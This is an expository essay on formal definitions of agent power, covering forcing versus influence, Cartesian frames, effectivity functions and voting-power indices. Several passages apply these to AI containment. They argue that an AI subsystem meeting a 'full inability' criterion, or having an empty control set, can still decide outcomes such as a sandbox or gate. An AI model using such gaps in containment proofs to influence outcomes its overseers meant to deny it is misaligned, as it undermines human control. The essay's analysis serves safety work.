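# Forcing an outcome versus influencing it in formal measures of agent power

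## Two questions about what an agent can do

In game theory, logic and research on artificial intelligence, an agent's power is its capacity to affect how a situation turns out. This capacity has two formal definitions. Under the first, an agent has power over an outcome if it can guarantee or prevent that outcome whatever anyone else does. Under the second, an agent has power over an outcome if, in some circumstances, one of its choices would lead to that outcome and another would not. A single voter in a large election cannot guarantee any result, but has some power under the second definition because that voter would decide the result if the other votes split evenly.

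The distinction matters for AI safety because many safety claims are claims about power. "The system cannot open its own sandbox" may mean that the system has no action that is guaranteed to open the sandbox regardless of what its operators do. It may also mean that nothing the system does could ever affect whether the sandbox is open. The second claim is much stronger, so proving the first does not establish it.

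### Rows and columns

A *game form* consists of a set of agents, a set of *actions* for each agent, and a rule that assigns an outcome to every combination of their actions. It does not include the agents' preferences; a game form with preferences added is a game. An *outcome set*, written S, is any collection of outcomes that someone might try to bring about or avoid, such as all outcomes in which a certain gate is open.

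For any one agent, the game form can be written as a table. Each row is an action x of that agent. Each column e is one way everything else could go, including the other agents' actions and, if the modeller chooses, factors such as the weather. The cell in row x and column e contains the outcome o(x, e). *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) builds a theory of agency on such tables. Four definitions follow from them.

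- An agent can *force* S (or guarantee it, or ensure it) if there is an action x such that, for all e, o(x, e) lies in S.
- It can *prevent* S if there is an action x such that, for all e, o(x, e) lies outside S.
- It *controls* S if it can force S and can also prevent S.
- It has *influence* over S if there are an e and two actions x and x′ such that o(x, e) lies in S and o(x′, e) lies outside S.

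To force S, the agent needs at least one row that lies entirely in S. To have influence over S, it needs at least one column with some cells in S and some outside.

Voting theorists describe influence in terms of a swing or a decisive voter. Basteck and Lojkine (2025), in *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, use an agent's *menu*, the set of outcomes it can reach by varying its own choice while the others' choices stay fixed. A voter is decisive if its menu is {Yes, No} rather than just {Yes}. Measuring how much influence an agent has, rather than whether it has any, requires weights on the columns. The usual definition, as in *Lectures on noise sensitivity and percolation* (2011), applies to a result that depends on several two-valued inputs. The influence of one input is the probability, when the inputs are drawn at random, that flipping it alone would flip the result.

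An agent can force an outcome only if a single choice produces it whatever the other agents do. In matching pennies, two players each lay down a coin, heads or tails up, and see whether the coins match. The first player has a matching choice for each choice the second might make, but no single choice matches both. As Wang (2026) points out in *Beyond Ability*, neither player alone can therefore force a match or a mismatch. If the first player sees the other coin before choosing, that player has four *strategies*, where a strategy is a complete plan with an action for every situation the agent might observe: always heads, always tails, copy, and do the opposite. Copying forces a match and doing the opposite forces a mismatch, so the player now controls the outcome with the same two actions as before. Whenever agents can observe things before they act, the rows of the table are strategies.

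### The warehouse gate

Chen, Ju and Ågotnes (2026) give a small example in *Representation Theorems for Actual Powers over Two-Agent General Concurrent Game Frames*. Two robots, a and b, send commands to a warehouse gate at the same time. Robot a has the higher authority and can open the gate, close it, or delegate. Robot b can command "open" or "close", but its command has no effect if a opens or closes the gate. In scenario 1, when a delegates, the gate follows b's command. In scenario 2, when a delegates, the gate closes whatever b commands. The table below has b as the agent in the rows.

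| b's command | a opens | a closes | a delegates, scenario 1 | a delegates, scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| open | open | closed | open | closed |
| close | open | closed | closed | closed |

Robot b can force neither outcome in either scenario. Each of its rows contains both an open gate and a closed one, because a might open the gate or close it. In scenario 1, the column in which a delegates contains both outcomes, so b has influence over whether the gate opens. In scenario 2, no column contains both outcomes, so b has no influence. A list of everything each robot can guarantee (its "alpha powers") is the same in both scenarios, which is why Chen and colleagues prefer a finer list, of "actual powers", that differs between them.

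Robot a controls the gate in both scenarios, meaning that it has one action that opens the gate whatever b does and another that closes it whatever b does. No action of b's can therefore guarantee either result. Wang proves more generally that when one side controls an outcome set, the other side can force neither that set nor its complement. Wang calls the second side's condition *full inability* and proposes it as a requirement for containing AI subsystems and a formal criterion for "complete strategic neutralization", but I doubt that it is enough to neutralize b in practice.

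Robot *b* meets the criterion of full inability in scenario 1, yet it decides the gate's position whenever *a* delegates. Wang acknowledges the underlying point in a remark on matching pennies, where each player is fully unable alone but matters in combination with the other. An agent that passes a containment test based on full inability therefore cannot guarantee an outcome, but it may still influence one.

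Two further cases lie between control and full inability. A member of a board that acts only by unanimous consent can block a motion but cannot force one to pass. If any one of several emergency monitors can shut a machine down, each can force a shutdown but none can prevent one, because another monitor may trigger it.

### How the notions relate

*Control implies influence.* Suppose x forces S and x′ prevents it. In any column e (there has to be at least one), the cell o(x, e) lies in S and o(x′, e) lies outside S. Every column is therefore mixed, which is far more than the definition of influence requires. Garrabrant uses the same step to show that an agent cannot control what it observes. If the agent can make its choice depend on whether S holds, no column can be mixed with respect to S.

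*An agent can have influence without being able to force anything* except the trivial set of all outcomes. Robot b in scenario 1 is an example. In matching pennies, a more extreme example, every column is mixed for both players, yet neither can force a match or a mismatch.

*The ability to force S does not imply influence over S.* Suppose the gate has rusted shut, so every cell of the table is "closed". Then b has an action after which the gate is closed whatever a does. By definition, b forces the gate to stay closed, even though b's choice makes no difference. This can happen only when S is inevitable, meaning that no combination of actions avoids it. If x forces S and S is not inevitable, some cell o(x′, e) lies outside S. The cell o(x, e), in the same column, lies in S, so the column is mixed and the agent has influence over S.

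Forcing an outcome and influencing it also differ in what happens when the model includes another possible environment, which adds a column to the matrix. The new column can destroy a guarantee, because a row guarantees an outcome only if it produces that outcome in every column. It cannot remove influence, because the agent's choice still changes the outcome in the same columns as before. Garrabrant gives the example of an agent that controls whether it carries an umbrella. If the model adds the possibility that a meteor strikes before the agent is born, the agent no longer controls anything, though its choice still determines whether it carries an umbrella in rain and in sunshine.

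An agent that can force an outcome may still have little influence over whether it occurs. Suppose that any one of ten monitors can shut a machine down, and that each triggers independently with probability one half. One monitor's choice matters only if the other nine do not trigger, so its influence is just 1/512, even though it can force a shutdown. *Boolean PCSPs through the lens of Fourier Analysis* (2026) gives the general figure for n inputs as 2 to the power 1 − n. Conversely, a player of matching pennies cannot force either result but has influence 1, the maximum, because turning over either coin always changes the result.

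The figure for the monitors depends heavily on that probability of one half. If each monitor triggers only one time in a hundred, the other nine all stay quiet about 91% of the time, and the influence of the tenth rises from 0.002 to 0.91, even though the machine and its wiring are the same.

### What every measure has to assume

Measuring these notions requires an assumption about what the other agents will do. One option is to assume they are hostile. The *worst-case value* of a goal is the most an agent can secure for it when everyone else acts to keep it low. Each of the agent's strategies has a minimum value over everyone else's strategies, and the worst-case value is the largest of these minimums. A second option is to assume that the others follow some known policy. A third is to assume they cooperate, and to maximise over their choices as well as the agent's own.

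Suppose b wants the gate open. If a is hostile, it closes the gate, so b's chance of success is 0 in both scenarios. If a is cooperative, it opens the gate, so b's chance is 1 in both, and b gets credit for something a did. If a instead chooses each of its three actions with probability one third, commanding "open" rather than "close" raises the chance of an open gate from one third to two thirds in scenario 1 but leaves it at one third in scenario 2. Only this known policy distinguishes the scenarios, and only because a sometimes delegates under it.

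Worst-case values can separate cases that look the same in a plain list of guarantees. In matching pennies, a player who tosses the coin fairly has a one-half probability of a match against any opponent. Robot b cannot secure an open gate with any probability above 0. Both are cases of full inability in a list of guarantees, because neither the player nor the robot can make the outcome certain.

An environment's hostility or friendliness can also vary by degree. Ortega and Legg (2018), in *Modeling Friends and Foes*, give the environment a baseline strategy and a parameter for how it departs from that baseline. At zero, the environment is indifferent and keeps to its baseline. Positive values move it towards strategies that raise the agent's expected payoff, negative values move it towards strategies that lower it, and values further from zero let it move further. Their example is a slot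 machine that places a reward behind one of two arms. An agent plays 1,000 rounds, either choosing arms at random or pulling one arm 500 times and then the other 500 times. An indifferent machine pays the same on average for both plans. A friendly machine pays more for the second plan, which is more predictable, and a hostile machine pays less for it.

There is a principled reason to measure power by the worst case. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, considers a person who sometimes does what an AI adviser recommends, and notes that "the futures the human can induce" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the adviser's messages. Oberman therefore defines the person's power as what they can guarantee whatever the messages are. The motive is partly political. On the republican view of freedom, a person is unfree when subject to someone else's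 arbitrary will, even if that will is never exercised. The drawback is that, in the gate example, the worst-case measure gives b the same score whether or not delegation works.

Once the other agents' behaviour is known, they can be treated as part of the environment. The standard model of one agent in an environment is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states. In each state the agent takes an action, and the state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. The agent collects a reward at each step, and later rewards are usually discounted by a constant factor per step. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each state, though more general policies may also randomise or depend on the past. Agent b faces an MDP if agent a repeats its one-third policy every minute, because a's behaviour is then part of the transition probabilities, but b faces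 a game if a is free to choose.

As with the other agents, one can average over chance or treat it as one more opponent. In *Algorithm and Strategy Construction for Sure-Almost-Sure Stochastic Parity Games*, Doyen and Guha (2026) describe a sender on a network that loses each message with probability p. If the sender keeps trying, the chance that the first k attempts all fail is p to the power k, which shrinks towards zero as k grows. The message therefore arrives *almost surely*, meaning with probability 1. It does not arrive *surely*, because this stricter standard requires it to arrive in every possible course of events, however improbable, and an endless run of losses is possible. Forcing requires the outcome "for all e", so it is the strict standard if the columns include the results of chance. Doyen and Guha note that engineers typically use the strict standard for critical requirements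 and accept probability 1 where they want good performance in a random environment.

Goals can enter a measure in two places. One is in predicting what the other agents will do, and Basteck and Lojkine recount a dispute among game theorists over whether goals should be used this way. Napel and Widgrén had measured power by how far the outcome shifts when an agent's preferences shift slightly. Braham and Holler argued that power is an ability, so it belongs to the game form and should be measured without reference to preferences. Basteck and Lojkine themselves fix the other agents' preferences at their actual values and let the agent's own preferences vary. In scenario 1, this gives b the menu {open, closed} on a day when a prefers to delegate and {open} on a day when a wants the gate open. That describes b's position on the day well enough, but it is a poor guide to what b could do if a's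 preferences changed.

Which outcomes count may also depend on the agent's own goals. *Empowerment*, the information-theoretic capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to later states, ignores goals altogether. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) compares it with a measure built on *capability*, the probability that a person would attain a given goal if they pursued it. POWER, a measure by Turner and colleagues, averages over many possible reward functions. Some comparisons don't require choosing which outcomes count. Oberman shows that if an agent can bring about from state B every future it can bring about from state A, then B is at least as good for every goal, and any measure that respects inclusion will rank B at least as high as A. Most pairs of states can't be ranked this way. In Oberman's example, a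 rich person who cannot leave the house and a person with little money who can travel freely each have futures open to them that the other lacks, so ranking them requires saying which futures matter and how much.

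## Listing what an agent can guarantee: effectivity functions and Cartesian frames

One way to describe an agent's power is to list every set of outcomes the agent can force. Game theorists do this for groups as well as individuals. A *coalition* is any set of players, including the empty set and the set of all players. An *effectivity function* E assigns each coalition C the family E(C) of outcome sets that C can force if its members coordinate.

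*Strategic Games and Truly Playable Effectivity Functions* (Goranko, Jamroga and Turrini, 2013) gives the example of two people who each go to either a Bach concert or a Stravinsky concert. The three possible outcomes are both at Bach, both at Stravinsky, and apart. Someone who picks Bach guarantees that the outcome lies in {both at Bach, apart}, and someone who picks Stravinsky guarantees {both at Stravinsky, apart}. The list of sets each person can guarantee contains those two and the set of all three outcomes. It doesn't contain {both at Bach, both at Stravinsky}, because neither person can guarantee that they end up together. As a pair, they can force any of the three outcomes. The empty coalition has no choices, so its list contains only the set of all outcomes.

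### Alpha and beta

The definition of forcing depends on who moves first. C is *alpha-effective* for a set X if C has a single joint action that puts the outcome in X whatever the other players do. C is *beta-effective* for X if, for every joint action of the others, C has some joint action that puts the outcome in X, which lets C choose its action after seeing theirs.

Alpha-effectivity implies beta-effectivity, since an action that forces an outcome whatever the others do is also a successful reply to each thing they might do. The converse fails in matching pennies, where Even wins if the coins match and Odd wins if they differ. Neither player can force a win, but each has a winning reply to whatever the other plays. Both are therefore beta-effective for winning, although only one of them can win. They cannot both move second, so their two beta-effectivity lists do not describe powers that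 they hold at the same time.

Now let the players randomise, and suppose Even plays heads with probability p. The coins match with probability p if Odd plays heads and 1 − p if Odd plays tails, so Even can guarantee only the smaller of these. It is largest, at 1/2, when p = 1/2. Odd can also guarantee 1/2, and since their chances of winning add up to 1, neither can guarantee more. If Odd plays heads and tails with equal probability, Even gains nothing by learning those probabilities in advance, because the advantage of moving second in matching pennies comes entirely from seeing the actual coin. Von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that in every finite two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, it makes no difference who has to commit to their probabilities first.

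The beta lists add no information, because they can be worked out from the alpha lists of all coalitions. C fails to be beta-effective for X exactly when the other players are alpha-effective for the complement of X, meaning that they have a joint action that keeps the outcome outside X whatever C does. At the warehouse gate, robot b is not beta-effective for an open gate in either scenario, because robot a can close it. Beta-effectiveness would require b to have a successful reply to every action of a's, whereas b has influence if its reply makes a difference for at least one of a's actions.

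### Which lists can come from a game

According to a representation theorem by the logician Marc Pauly, an effectivity function is the alpha-effectivity function of some game if and only if it is *playable*, meaning that it meets five conditions.

- *Monotonicity*: a coalition that can force X can force every set that contains X.
- *Liveness*: no coalition can force the empty set.
- *Safety*: every coalition can force the set of all outcomes.
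- *Superadditivity*: if two coalitions without common members can force X and Y respectively, together they can force the outcome to lie in both.
- *Maximality*: if the empty coalition cannot force the complement of X, then all the players together can force X.

Superadditivity sets only a lower limit on what a merged coalition can guarantee. If both concert-goers choose Bach, each choice alone guarantees an outcome in {both at Bach, apart}. Superadditivity implies that the pair can guarantee the intersection of these two sets, which is the same set, but their choices together guarantee that both are at Bach.

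Half of the theorem is wrong, because although every game gives a playable function, Goranko and colleagues found playable functions that no game gives. Their counterexample has one player, and its outcomes are the natural numbers. The player can force exactly the infinite sets of numbers, and the empty coalition can force exactly the sets that leave out only finitely many numbers. This function meets all five conditions, but no game gives it. In a one-player game each strategy leads to a single number, so the player could force the set containing just that number, which is finite.

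They traced the mistake to a step in Pauly's proof that fixes the choices of a coalition's members, which achieves nothing when the coalition has no members. They add a sixth condition, which requires that whenever all the players together can force X, they can force some particular outcome in X. Functions that meet all six conditions are *truly playable*, and these correspond exactly to games. With finitely many outcomes, the first five conditions imply the sixth, so the error does not affect the gate or any other finite example. Adding a player who picks the final outcome also rescues a function that fails the sixth condition. The original coalitions, except the empty one, keep their powers.

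The theorem lets a logician ignore the actions and reason from the lists alone. Pauly's *Coalition Logic* does this with an operator [C]φ, read "C can ensure φ", which is true at a state if the set of states where φ holds is on C's list there. At the gate, [a]open and [a]closed are true, while [b]open and [b]closed are false. Replacing playable with truly playable functions does not change which formulas are valid, so Pauly's axioms for the logic do not need to change.

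Coalition Logic covers one step ahead. *Alternating-time temporal logic* (ATL), developed by Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, covers whole courses of events. Its operator ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ precedes a temporal phrase such as "next φ", "always φ" or "φ until ψ". The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ always φ is true if C has a strategy under which φ holds at every moment, whatever everyone else does. For example, a formula of this form can express the requirement that a plant's operators be able to keep a valve shut forever. In *State and Path Coalition Effectivity Models for Logics of Multi-Player Games*, Goranko and Jamroga extend the lists of what coalitions can guarantee to courses of events, using separate effectivity functions for the long-term operators and another kind of model based on whole paths.

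### What the lists leave out

The alpha lists are the same in both gate scenarios, so no formula of Coalition Logic is true in one and false in the other. The same goes for ATL, because "always" and "until" can be computed by applying the one-step operator repeatedly. An engineer with only these lists could not tell whether delegation at the gate was working.

Chen and colleagues' remedy is to record, for each action, which outcomes remain possible once the coalition has taken it. They call a set X *safe* for an action if the action guarantees that the outcome lies in X, and *tight* if every outcome in X can still happen after the action. An alpha power is a set that is safe for some available action, and an *actual power* is a set that is both safe and tight for the same action. In a longer treatment, *Representation theorems for actual and alpha powers over two-agent general concurrent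 game frames*, Chen, Ju and Ågotnes (2026) list both kinds of power for every coalition at the gate. In the table, O stands for an open gate and C for a closed one.

| Coalition | Alpha powers, both scenarios | Actual powers, scenario 1 | Actual powers, scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | {O, C} | {O, C} | {O, C} |
| a | {O}, {C}, {O, C} | {O}, {C}, {O, C} | {O}, {C} |
| b | {O, C} | {O, C} | {O, C} |
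| a and b | {O}, {C}, {O, C} | {O}, {C} | {O}, {C} |

The difference is in a's row. In scenario 1, delegating leaves both outcomes possible, so {O, C} is one of a's actual powers. In scenario 2, delegating closes the gate, just as the command to close it does. The set {O, C} is still on a's alpha list only by monotonicity, because anyone who can force {O} can also force {O, C}.

Robot b's row is the same in both scenarios, even for actual powers, because each of its commands leaves both outcomes possible. Finding b's influence requires the list of everyone else's powers. If the actions of all the agents together settle the outcome, b has influence over S exactly when the coalition of all the others has an actual power that contains outcomes both inside and outside S. The others can then act in a way that leaves only b's action to decide whether the outcome is in S. Robot a has such a power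 in scenario 1 but not in scenario 2.

We can therefore tell from an agent's actual powers whether it has influence, but not how much. If a had ten different buttons that all delegated to b, its list would still contain {O, C} only once. To estimate how often b decides the gate's position, we need the probability that a presses one of those buttons.

Some logics do use this extra information. In Goranko and Enqvist's *Socially Friendly Coalition Logic*, the formula [C](φ; ψ₁, …, ψₖ) means that C has an action that guarantees φ and still allows the other agents to bring about each of ψ₁ to ψₖ. With a trivial φ, the formula can express "a can act so that b can still open the gate and can still close it", which is true in scenario 1 and false in scenario 2. The operator suits requirements that combine a limit on what can happen with a free choice within it, such as a thermostat that keeps a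 room between 18 and 24 degrees and lets the occupant pick the temperature. Coalition Logic can express the limit but not the free choice.

### From two agents to three

Pauly's question of which families of powers can come from a game arises again for actual powers, and the answer depends on what counts as a game. The standard model assumes that every coalition always has some action available (*seriality*), that separate coalitions can combine their actions freely (*independence*), and that everyone's actions together settle the outcome (*determinism*). Seriality fails once a game of rock-paper-scissors is over, because nobody has a move left. Independence fails when a room has only one chair, because either of two people can sit on it but they cannot both do so at once. Determinism fails when someone tilts a table with a vase on it, because the vase may or may not break. Keeping or dropping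 each assumption gives eight classes of games.

Chen and colleagues characterise the actual powers in all eight classes for two agents, and their longer paper does the same for alpha powers. Four conditions hold in every class. The empty coalition has at most one power. No power is the empty set. Every power of a coalition lies inside some power of each smaller coalition within it. Every power of a coalition is also a union of powers of any larger coalition that contains it. At the gate, for instance, the set {O, C} that a leaves open by delegating is the union of {O} and {C}, each of which a and b can force together. Each of the three assumptions adds its own condition.

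The hard part of the proof is building a game from lists that meet the conditions. Chen and colleagues make three groups of actions for each agent, with several actions for each power. They pair the first group of one agent with the second group of the other, the second with the third, and the third with the first, so that each action leaves open exactly the outcomes it should.

This construction fails with three agents because coalitions can overlap. Any joint action of a, b and c contains an action of the pair {a, b} and an action of the pair {a, c}, and a's action must be the same in both. The four conditions compare a coalition only with coalitions that contain it, so they do not ensure this match. The counterexample has four outcomes: t₁, t₂, u and v. All three agents together have an action that leaves exactly t₁ and t₂ possible. The only power of {a, b} that contains both outcomes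 is {t₁, t₂, u}, and the only power of {a, c} that contains both is {t₁, t₂, v}. So a must have taken an action that leaves all four outcomes possible. But a's list of powers contains only {t₁, t₂, u} and {t₁, t₂, v}, so no game has these powers, even though the lists satisfy all four conditions.

A sequel by Chen, Ju and Ågotnes (2026), *Representation theorems for actual and alpha powers over general concurrent game frames*, solves part of the problem. It replaces the comparison of single powers with *profiles*, which keep track of overlaps by assigning one power to every coalition at once. This gives a characterisation for any finite number of agents in the four classes that do not assume independence. For independent games, the paper gives a characterisation that uses abstract labels in place of joint actions, but it is not known whether one exists in terms of powers alone.

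Their example of the difficulty is easy to explain in terms of influence. Take three agents who choose freely between actions, and two possible outcomes. Suppose that any single agent's action leaves both outcomes open, while the actions of any two agents always settle the outcome. This is impossible, even though the lists look consistent and satisfy the natural condition on profiles that Chen and colleagues try first. If two agents always settle the outcome, the third never has influence. This is true of each agent, so changing the three actions one at a time can never change the outcome, and only one outcome is possible, not two. A majority vote among three people avoids the contradiction because two voters who disagree leave the decision to the third.

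### Keeping the whole matrix

A *Cartesian frame* keeps the actions in a table, with the agent's choices as rows, the environment's choices as columns, and a possible world in each cell. Garrabrant writes Ensure for the family of sets of worlds that the agent can force, Prevent for those it can prevent, and Ctrl for those it can control, which are the sets it can both force and prevent.

Ensure is the agent's alpha list when everything else in the world is treated as the opposing coalition. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* offers these families as a replacement for the usual idea of an agent's outputs. It is hard to say whether a speaker's output is the movement of the mouth or the words, but the question stops mattering if one asks instead which facts about the world the speaker can make true or false.

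The matrix below uses the umbrella example again. The letters u and n stand for carrying an umbrella and not carrying one, and r and s stand for rain and sun. In the third column, a meteor (m) struck before the agent was born.

| Agent's choice | Rain | Sun | Meteor |
|---|---|---|---|
| always carry | ur | us | m |
| never carry | nr | ns | m |
| carry only in rain | ur | ns | m |
| carry only in sun | nr | us | m |

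With only the top two rows and the first two columns, the agent can ensure {ur, us} by carrying the umbrella and {nr, ns} by leaving it at home. Ensure contains these two sets and every larger set that includes either one, seven in all. Ctrl contains only {ur, us} and {nr, ns}, because the agent can ensure each one and can prevent it by ensuring the other.

If the agent can see the weather before it leaves, the third and fourth rows become available. The agent can now ensure {ur, ns}, the worlds in which it carries the umbrella exactly when it rains, and {nr, us}, the reverse. Ensure grows to nine sets and Ctrl to four.

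When the meteor is added, Ensure still has nine members, but Ctrl is empty. Every row now contains m, so every set the agent can ensure includes m and every set it can prevent excludes m, which means it can't both ensure and prevent the same set. By the same argument, a single column with the same entry in every row empties Ctrl in any frame, however much the agent decides in the other columns.

*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* acknowledges that this is counter-intuitive and suggests two ways around it. One is to treat the ensurable sets as the agent's outputs, which still include {ur, us, m}, or "if there is no meteor, I carry an umbrella". The other is an operation called *assuming*, which deletes columns. Assuming that no meteor strikes deletes the third column and restores the four controllable sets.

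Assuming gives the right answer here because the meteor is obviously irrelevant. In other cases, the result depends mostly on which columns are deleted. In matching pennies, deleting either column gives the remaining player complete control, and nothing in the matrix favours deleting one over the other. At the gate in scenario 1, robot b controls the gate if we assume that a delegates, and controls nothing if we assume that a closes it. In general, an agent has influence over S exactly when it controls S under at least one assumption about everything else, where each assumption picks out a single column.

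### When the powerless agent decides

The full matrix contains all of this information, but summarising it by Ensure, Prevent and Ctrl loses some of it. Garrabrant, Daniel Herrmann and Josiah Lopez-Wild treat two frames as equivalent if they become the same once duplicate rows and columns are removed. This comparison distinguishes the two gate scenarios. Robot b's two rows differ in scenario 1, but in scenario 2 they are identical, so they collapse into one and b has no choice left. Ctrl does not distinguish the scenarios, because it is empty for b in both.

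The size of the loss depends on how often the awkward columns occur, which none of the three families records. If the chance of a meteor is one in a million, then with probability 0.999999 the agent's choice settles whether it carries an umbrella, but Ctrl is still empty. A safety case that relied on an AI system having an empty Ctrl would not account for these probabilities either. If the model included a possible power cut that left the world in the same state whatever the system did, Ctrl would be empty, even though the system would behave exactly as before while the power was on.

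Checking the parts of a system separately can also miss control that they give together. Suppose one device has a setting that always turns a lamp on, a second has a setting that always turns it off, and each has another setting whose result depends on the environment. Neither device alone gives its user control of the lamp, but a user who can choose between them controls it. *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* originally stated that choosing between two frames adds no control beyond what each gives separately. The claim was removed from the post after a reader supplied a counterexample with this structure. An auditor of an AI system's tools would do better to list what each tool can ensure and combine the lists, because an agent with a free choice of tool can ensure whatever any one of them can.

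Guarantees can even rank agents in the opposite order to influence. In Garrabrant's theory, one agent is at least as strong as another if there is a *morphism* between their frames. This map matches each option of the weaker agent with an option of the stronger one, and each environment of the stronger agent with an environment of the weaker one, so that the outcomes agree. An agent can become stronger in this sense by gaining rows, as when a driver discovers an extra road, or by losing columns. If we delete every column of robot b's frame in scenario 1 except the one in which a closes the gate, b becomes strictly stronger because it can now "ensure" a closed gate, but it loses the only case in which its command made any difference.

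## Votes: swinging a decision and forcing it by coalition

Voting theorists have a standard measure of how often an agent decides the outcome, which lists of guarantees leave out. Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist and psychiatrist, published it in 1946, and the American lawyer John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1965. In a yes-or-no vote, the *Penrose-Banzhaf measure* is the probability that a voter is *pivotal*, meaning that their vote decides the outcome, when every other voter votes by tossing a fair coin. With n voters, the others can divide in 2 to the power n − 1 equally likely ways, and the measure is the fraction of those in which the voter is pivotal.

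With three voters and majority rule, a voter is pivotal if the other two disagree. They disagree in two of the four ways they can vote, so each voter's influence is 1/2. With 101 voters, the other 100 must split 50–50, which happens with probability 0.08. No single voter can force a result in either case. *Voting Power* (Napel, 2017) approximates a voter's influence in a large electorate of n voters as √(2/(πn)), so quadrupling the electorate halves each voter's influence.

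Influence need not be proportional to voting weight. In Napel's example, a council's three members hold 48%, 37% and 15% of the votes, and a proposal needs a simple majority. Any two members can pass it, so each has an influence of 1/2.

The coin tosses are meant to separate the effect of the voting rule from that of the voters' opinions. Real opinions can change the numbers a great deal. If each of the other 100 voters says yes with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5, the chance of a 50–50 split falls from 0.08 to 0.01.

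### Success, luck and shares of a prize

According to Felsenthal and Machover's *Voting Power Measurement* (2004), Penrose originally defined a voter's power, in 1946, as the amount by which the voter's chance of being on the winning side exceeds one half. He then observed that this is half the chance of being decisive. A voter in a committee of three is therefore on the winning side with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and one of 101 voters with probability 0.54.

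In 1980 the political philosopher Brian Barry proposed dividing success into decisiveness and luck, and Annick Laruelle and Federico Valenciano later defined these terms exactly. A voter *succeeds* if the result matches their vote, and is *lucky* if they succeed without being pivotal. Under any rule in which an extra yes vote never hurts a proposal, a pivotal voter always succeeds, so the chance of success is the chance of being pivotal plus the chance of being lucky. For three voters, this is 3/4 = 1/2 + 1/4. For 101 voters, it is 0.54 = 0.08 + 0.46, so most of the success is luck. Even a voter whose ballot is not counted gets the result they want half the time.

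Napel points out that Penrose's link between success and decisiveness holds only if all divisions of the voters are equally likely. In the electorate where the others say yes with probability 0.6, a yes-voter gets their way about 98% of the time but is pivotal 1% of the time. How often an agent gets what it wants is therefore poor evidence of how much influence it has.

Another confusion is about what voters gain from power. In *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, Felsenthal and Machover (2000) distinguish *I-power*, a voter's influence over whether a proposal passes, from *P-power*, a voter's expected share of a prize that the winning side divides among its members. In their view, the Penrose-Banzhaf measure is the right one for I-power, while the Shapley-Shubik index of 1954 is an attempt to measure P-power. If voters join the yes side one at a time in random order, a voter's Shapley-Shubik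 index is the probability that their arrival completes a winning majority, so the indices of all the voters add up to 1.

The two measures differ even for a committee of three. If the committee switches from majority rule to unanimity, each member's Penrose-Banzhaf influence falls from 1/2 to 1/4, because a member is now pivotal only if both of the others vote yes. The Shapley-Shubik index stays at 1/3, because it measures each member's share of a prize, and the shares are still equal.

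Felsenthal and Machover regard the random line of voters as a way to calculate the index, not a believable account of how majorities form. Napel is more accommodating and compares the indices to different maps of the same country. If voters choose a policy on a scale, such as a tax rate, and their ideal points are independent draws from the same distribution, the Shapley-Shubik index is the chance that the majority settles on a given voter's ideal point. On that reading, the index also measures influence, in a vote with more than two possible outcomes.

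The distinction matters when voters consider joining forces. Garrett and Tsebelis, two critics of power indices, ask why four Mediterranean governments in the European Union's Council of Ministers would vote as a bloc, since their combined share of all the members' influence would fall from 0.32 to 0.25. If the governments were dividing a fixed prize, this would be a good reason to stay apart. Felsenthal and Machover reply that the bloc's chance of being decisive would be 0.355, while the four governments' separate chances add up to 0.325. They also warn against reading much into that sum, because two governments can be decisive in the same vote. In the committee of three, the members' influences add up to 3/2, which is too large to be a probability.

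### Votes that nobody needed

If three people vote 3–0 for a proposal, none of them is pivotal, because it would still have passed 2–1 if any one of them had voted against it. Abizadeh and Vetta (2021), in *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates*, argue that each of the three still helped to cause the result. Measures based on pivotal votes count only *full* efficacy, where the result depends on a single vote, and leave out *partial* efficacy, where a vote helps to cause the result without being pivotal.

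Their alternative gives each voter a score in every possible division of the votes. A pivotal voter scores 1, and a voter on the losing side scores 0. A voter who is on the winning side but not pivotal gets the average of their scores in all the divisions that could result if one member of the winning side defected without changing the result. Those scores are calculated in the same way, which is why the measure is called recursive. After a 3–0 vote, any of the three voters could defect, leaving a 2–1 vote. A given voter is pivotal in two of these 2–1 votes and on the losing side in the third, so their score is 2/3. The measure of a voter's power is their average score over all divisions, which for three voters is also 2/3, compared with a Penrose-Banzhaf measure of 1/2.

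The score can also be read as the chance that a voter becomes pivotal at some point if members of the winning side defect one at a time, at random, for as long as the result holds. Abizadeh and Vetta give the example of a vote in which a proposal needs 8 points and the voters have 5, 4, 3 and 2. The voter with 4 points is pivotal in three of the eight ways the others can vote, an influence of 0.38, but has a recursive power of 53/96, or about 0.55.

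The objection is strongest when the question is who contributed to a result, as when assigning blame for a vote. If the question is what a voter could have changed, zero is the right answer for a 3–0 vote, since no one could have changed the result alone. The measures also agree on who has no power, since Abizadeh and Vetta prove that, when all divisions are equally likely, their measure is zero only for voters who are never pivotal.

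### From small influences to near-certain forcing

Penrose also calculated the power of a "resolute" bloc, whose members always vote together while everyone else votes at random. Suppose 21 of 101 voters form such a bloc and vote yes. The proposal needs 30 yes votes from the other 80 voters, who cast 40 on average, so it passes with probability 0.99. To be certain of passing it, the bloc would need 51 members. Under majority rule with n voters, a bloc of a few times √n almost always gets the outcome it votes for, because the random votes of the others largely cancel out.

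Other rules are harder to sway. In 1985 the computer scientists Michael Ben-Or and Nathan Linial studied how a group of players could agree on a random bit when some of the players cheat. One of their rules puts the voters in groups of three, takes the majority in each group, puts the results in groups of three, and repeats this until one result is left. To force the final result, a coalition has to control two of the three results that feed into it, two of the three that feed into each of those, and so on down to the votes. The number it must control doubles at each level while the number of voters triples, so about n^0.63 voters can force the result with certainty. Coalitions much smaller than that have little effect. With a million voters, forcing the result takes about 6,000 voters under this rule and 500,001 under majority rule. But if the other votes are random, a coalition of around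 √n voters, or 1,000, can control majority rule with high probability, and this rule takes more.

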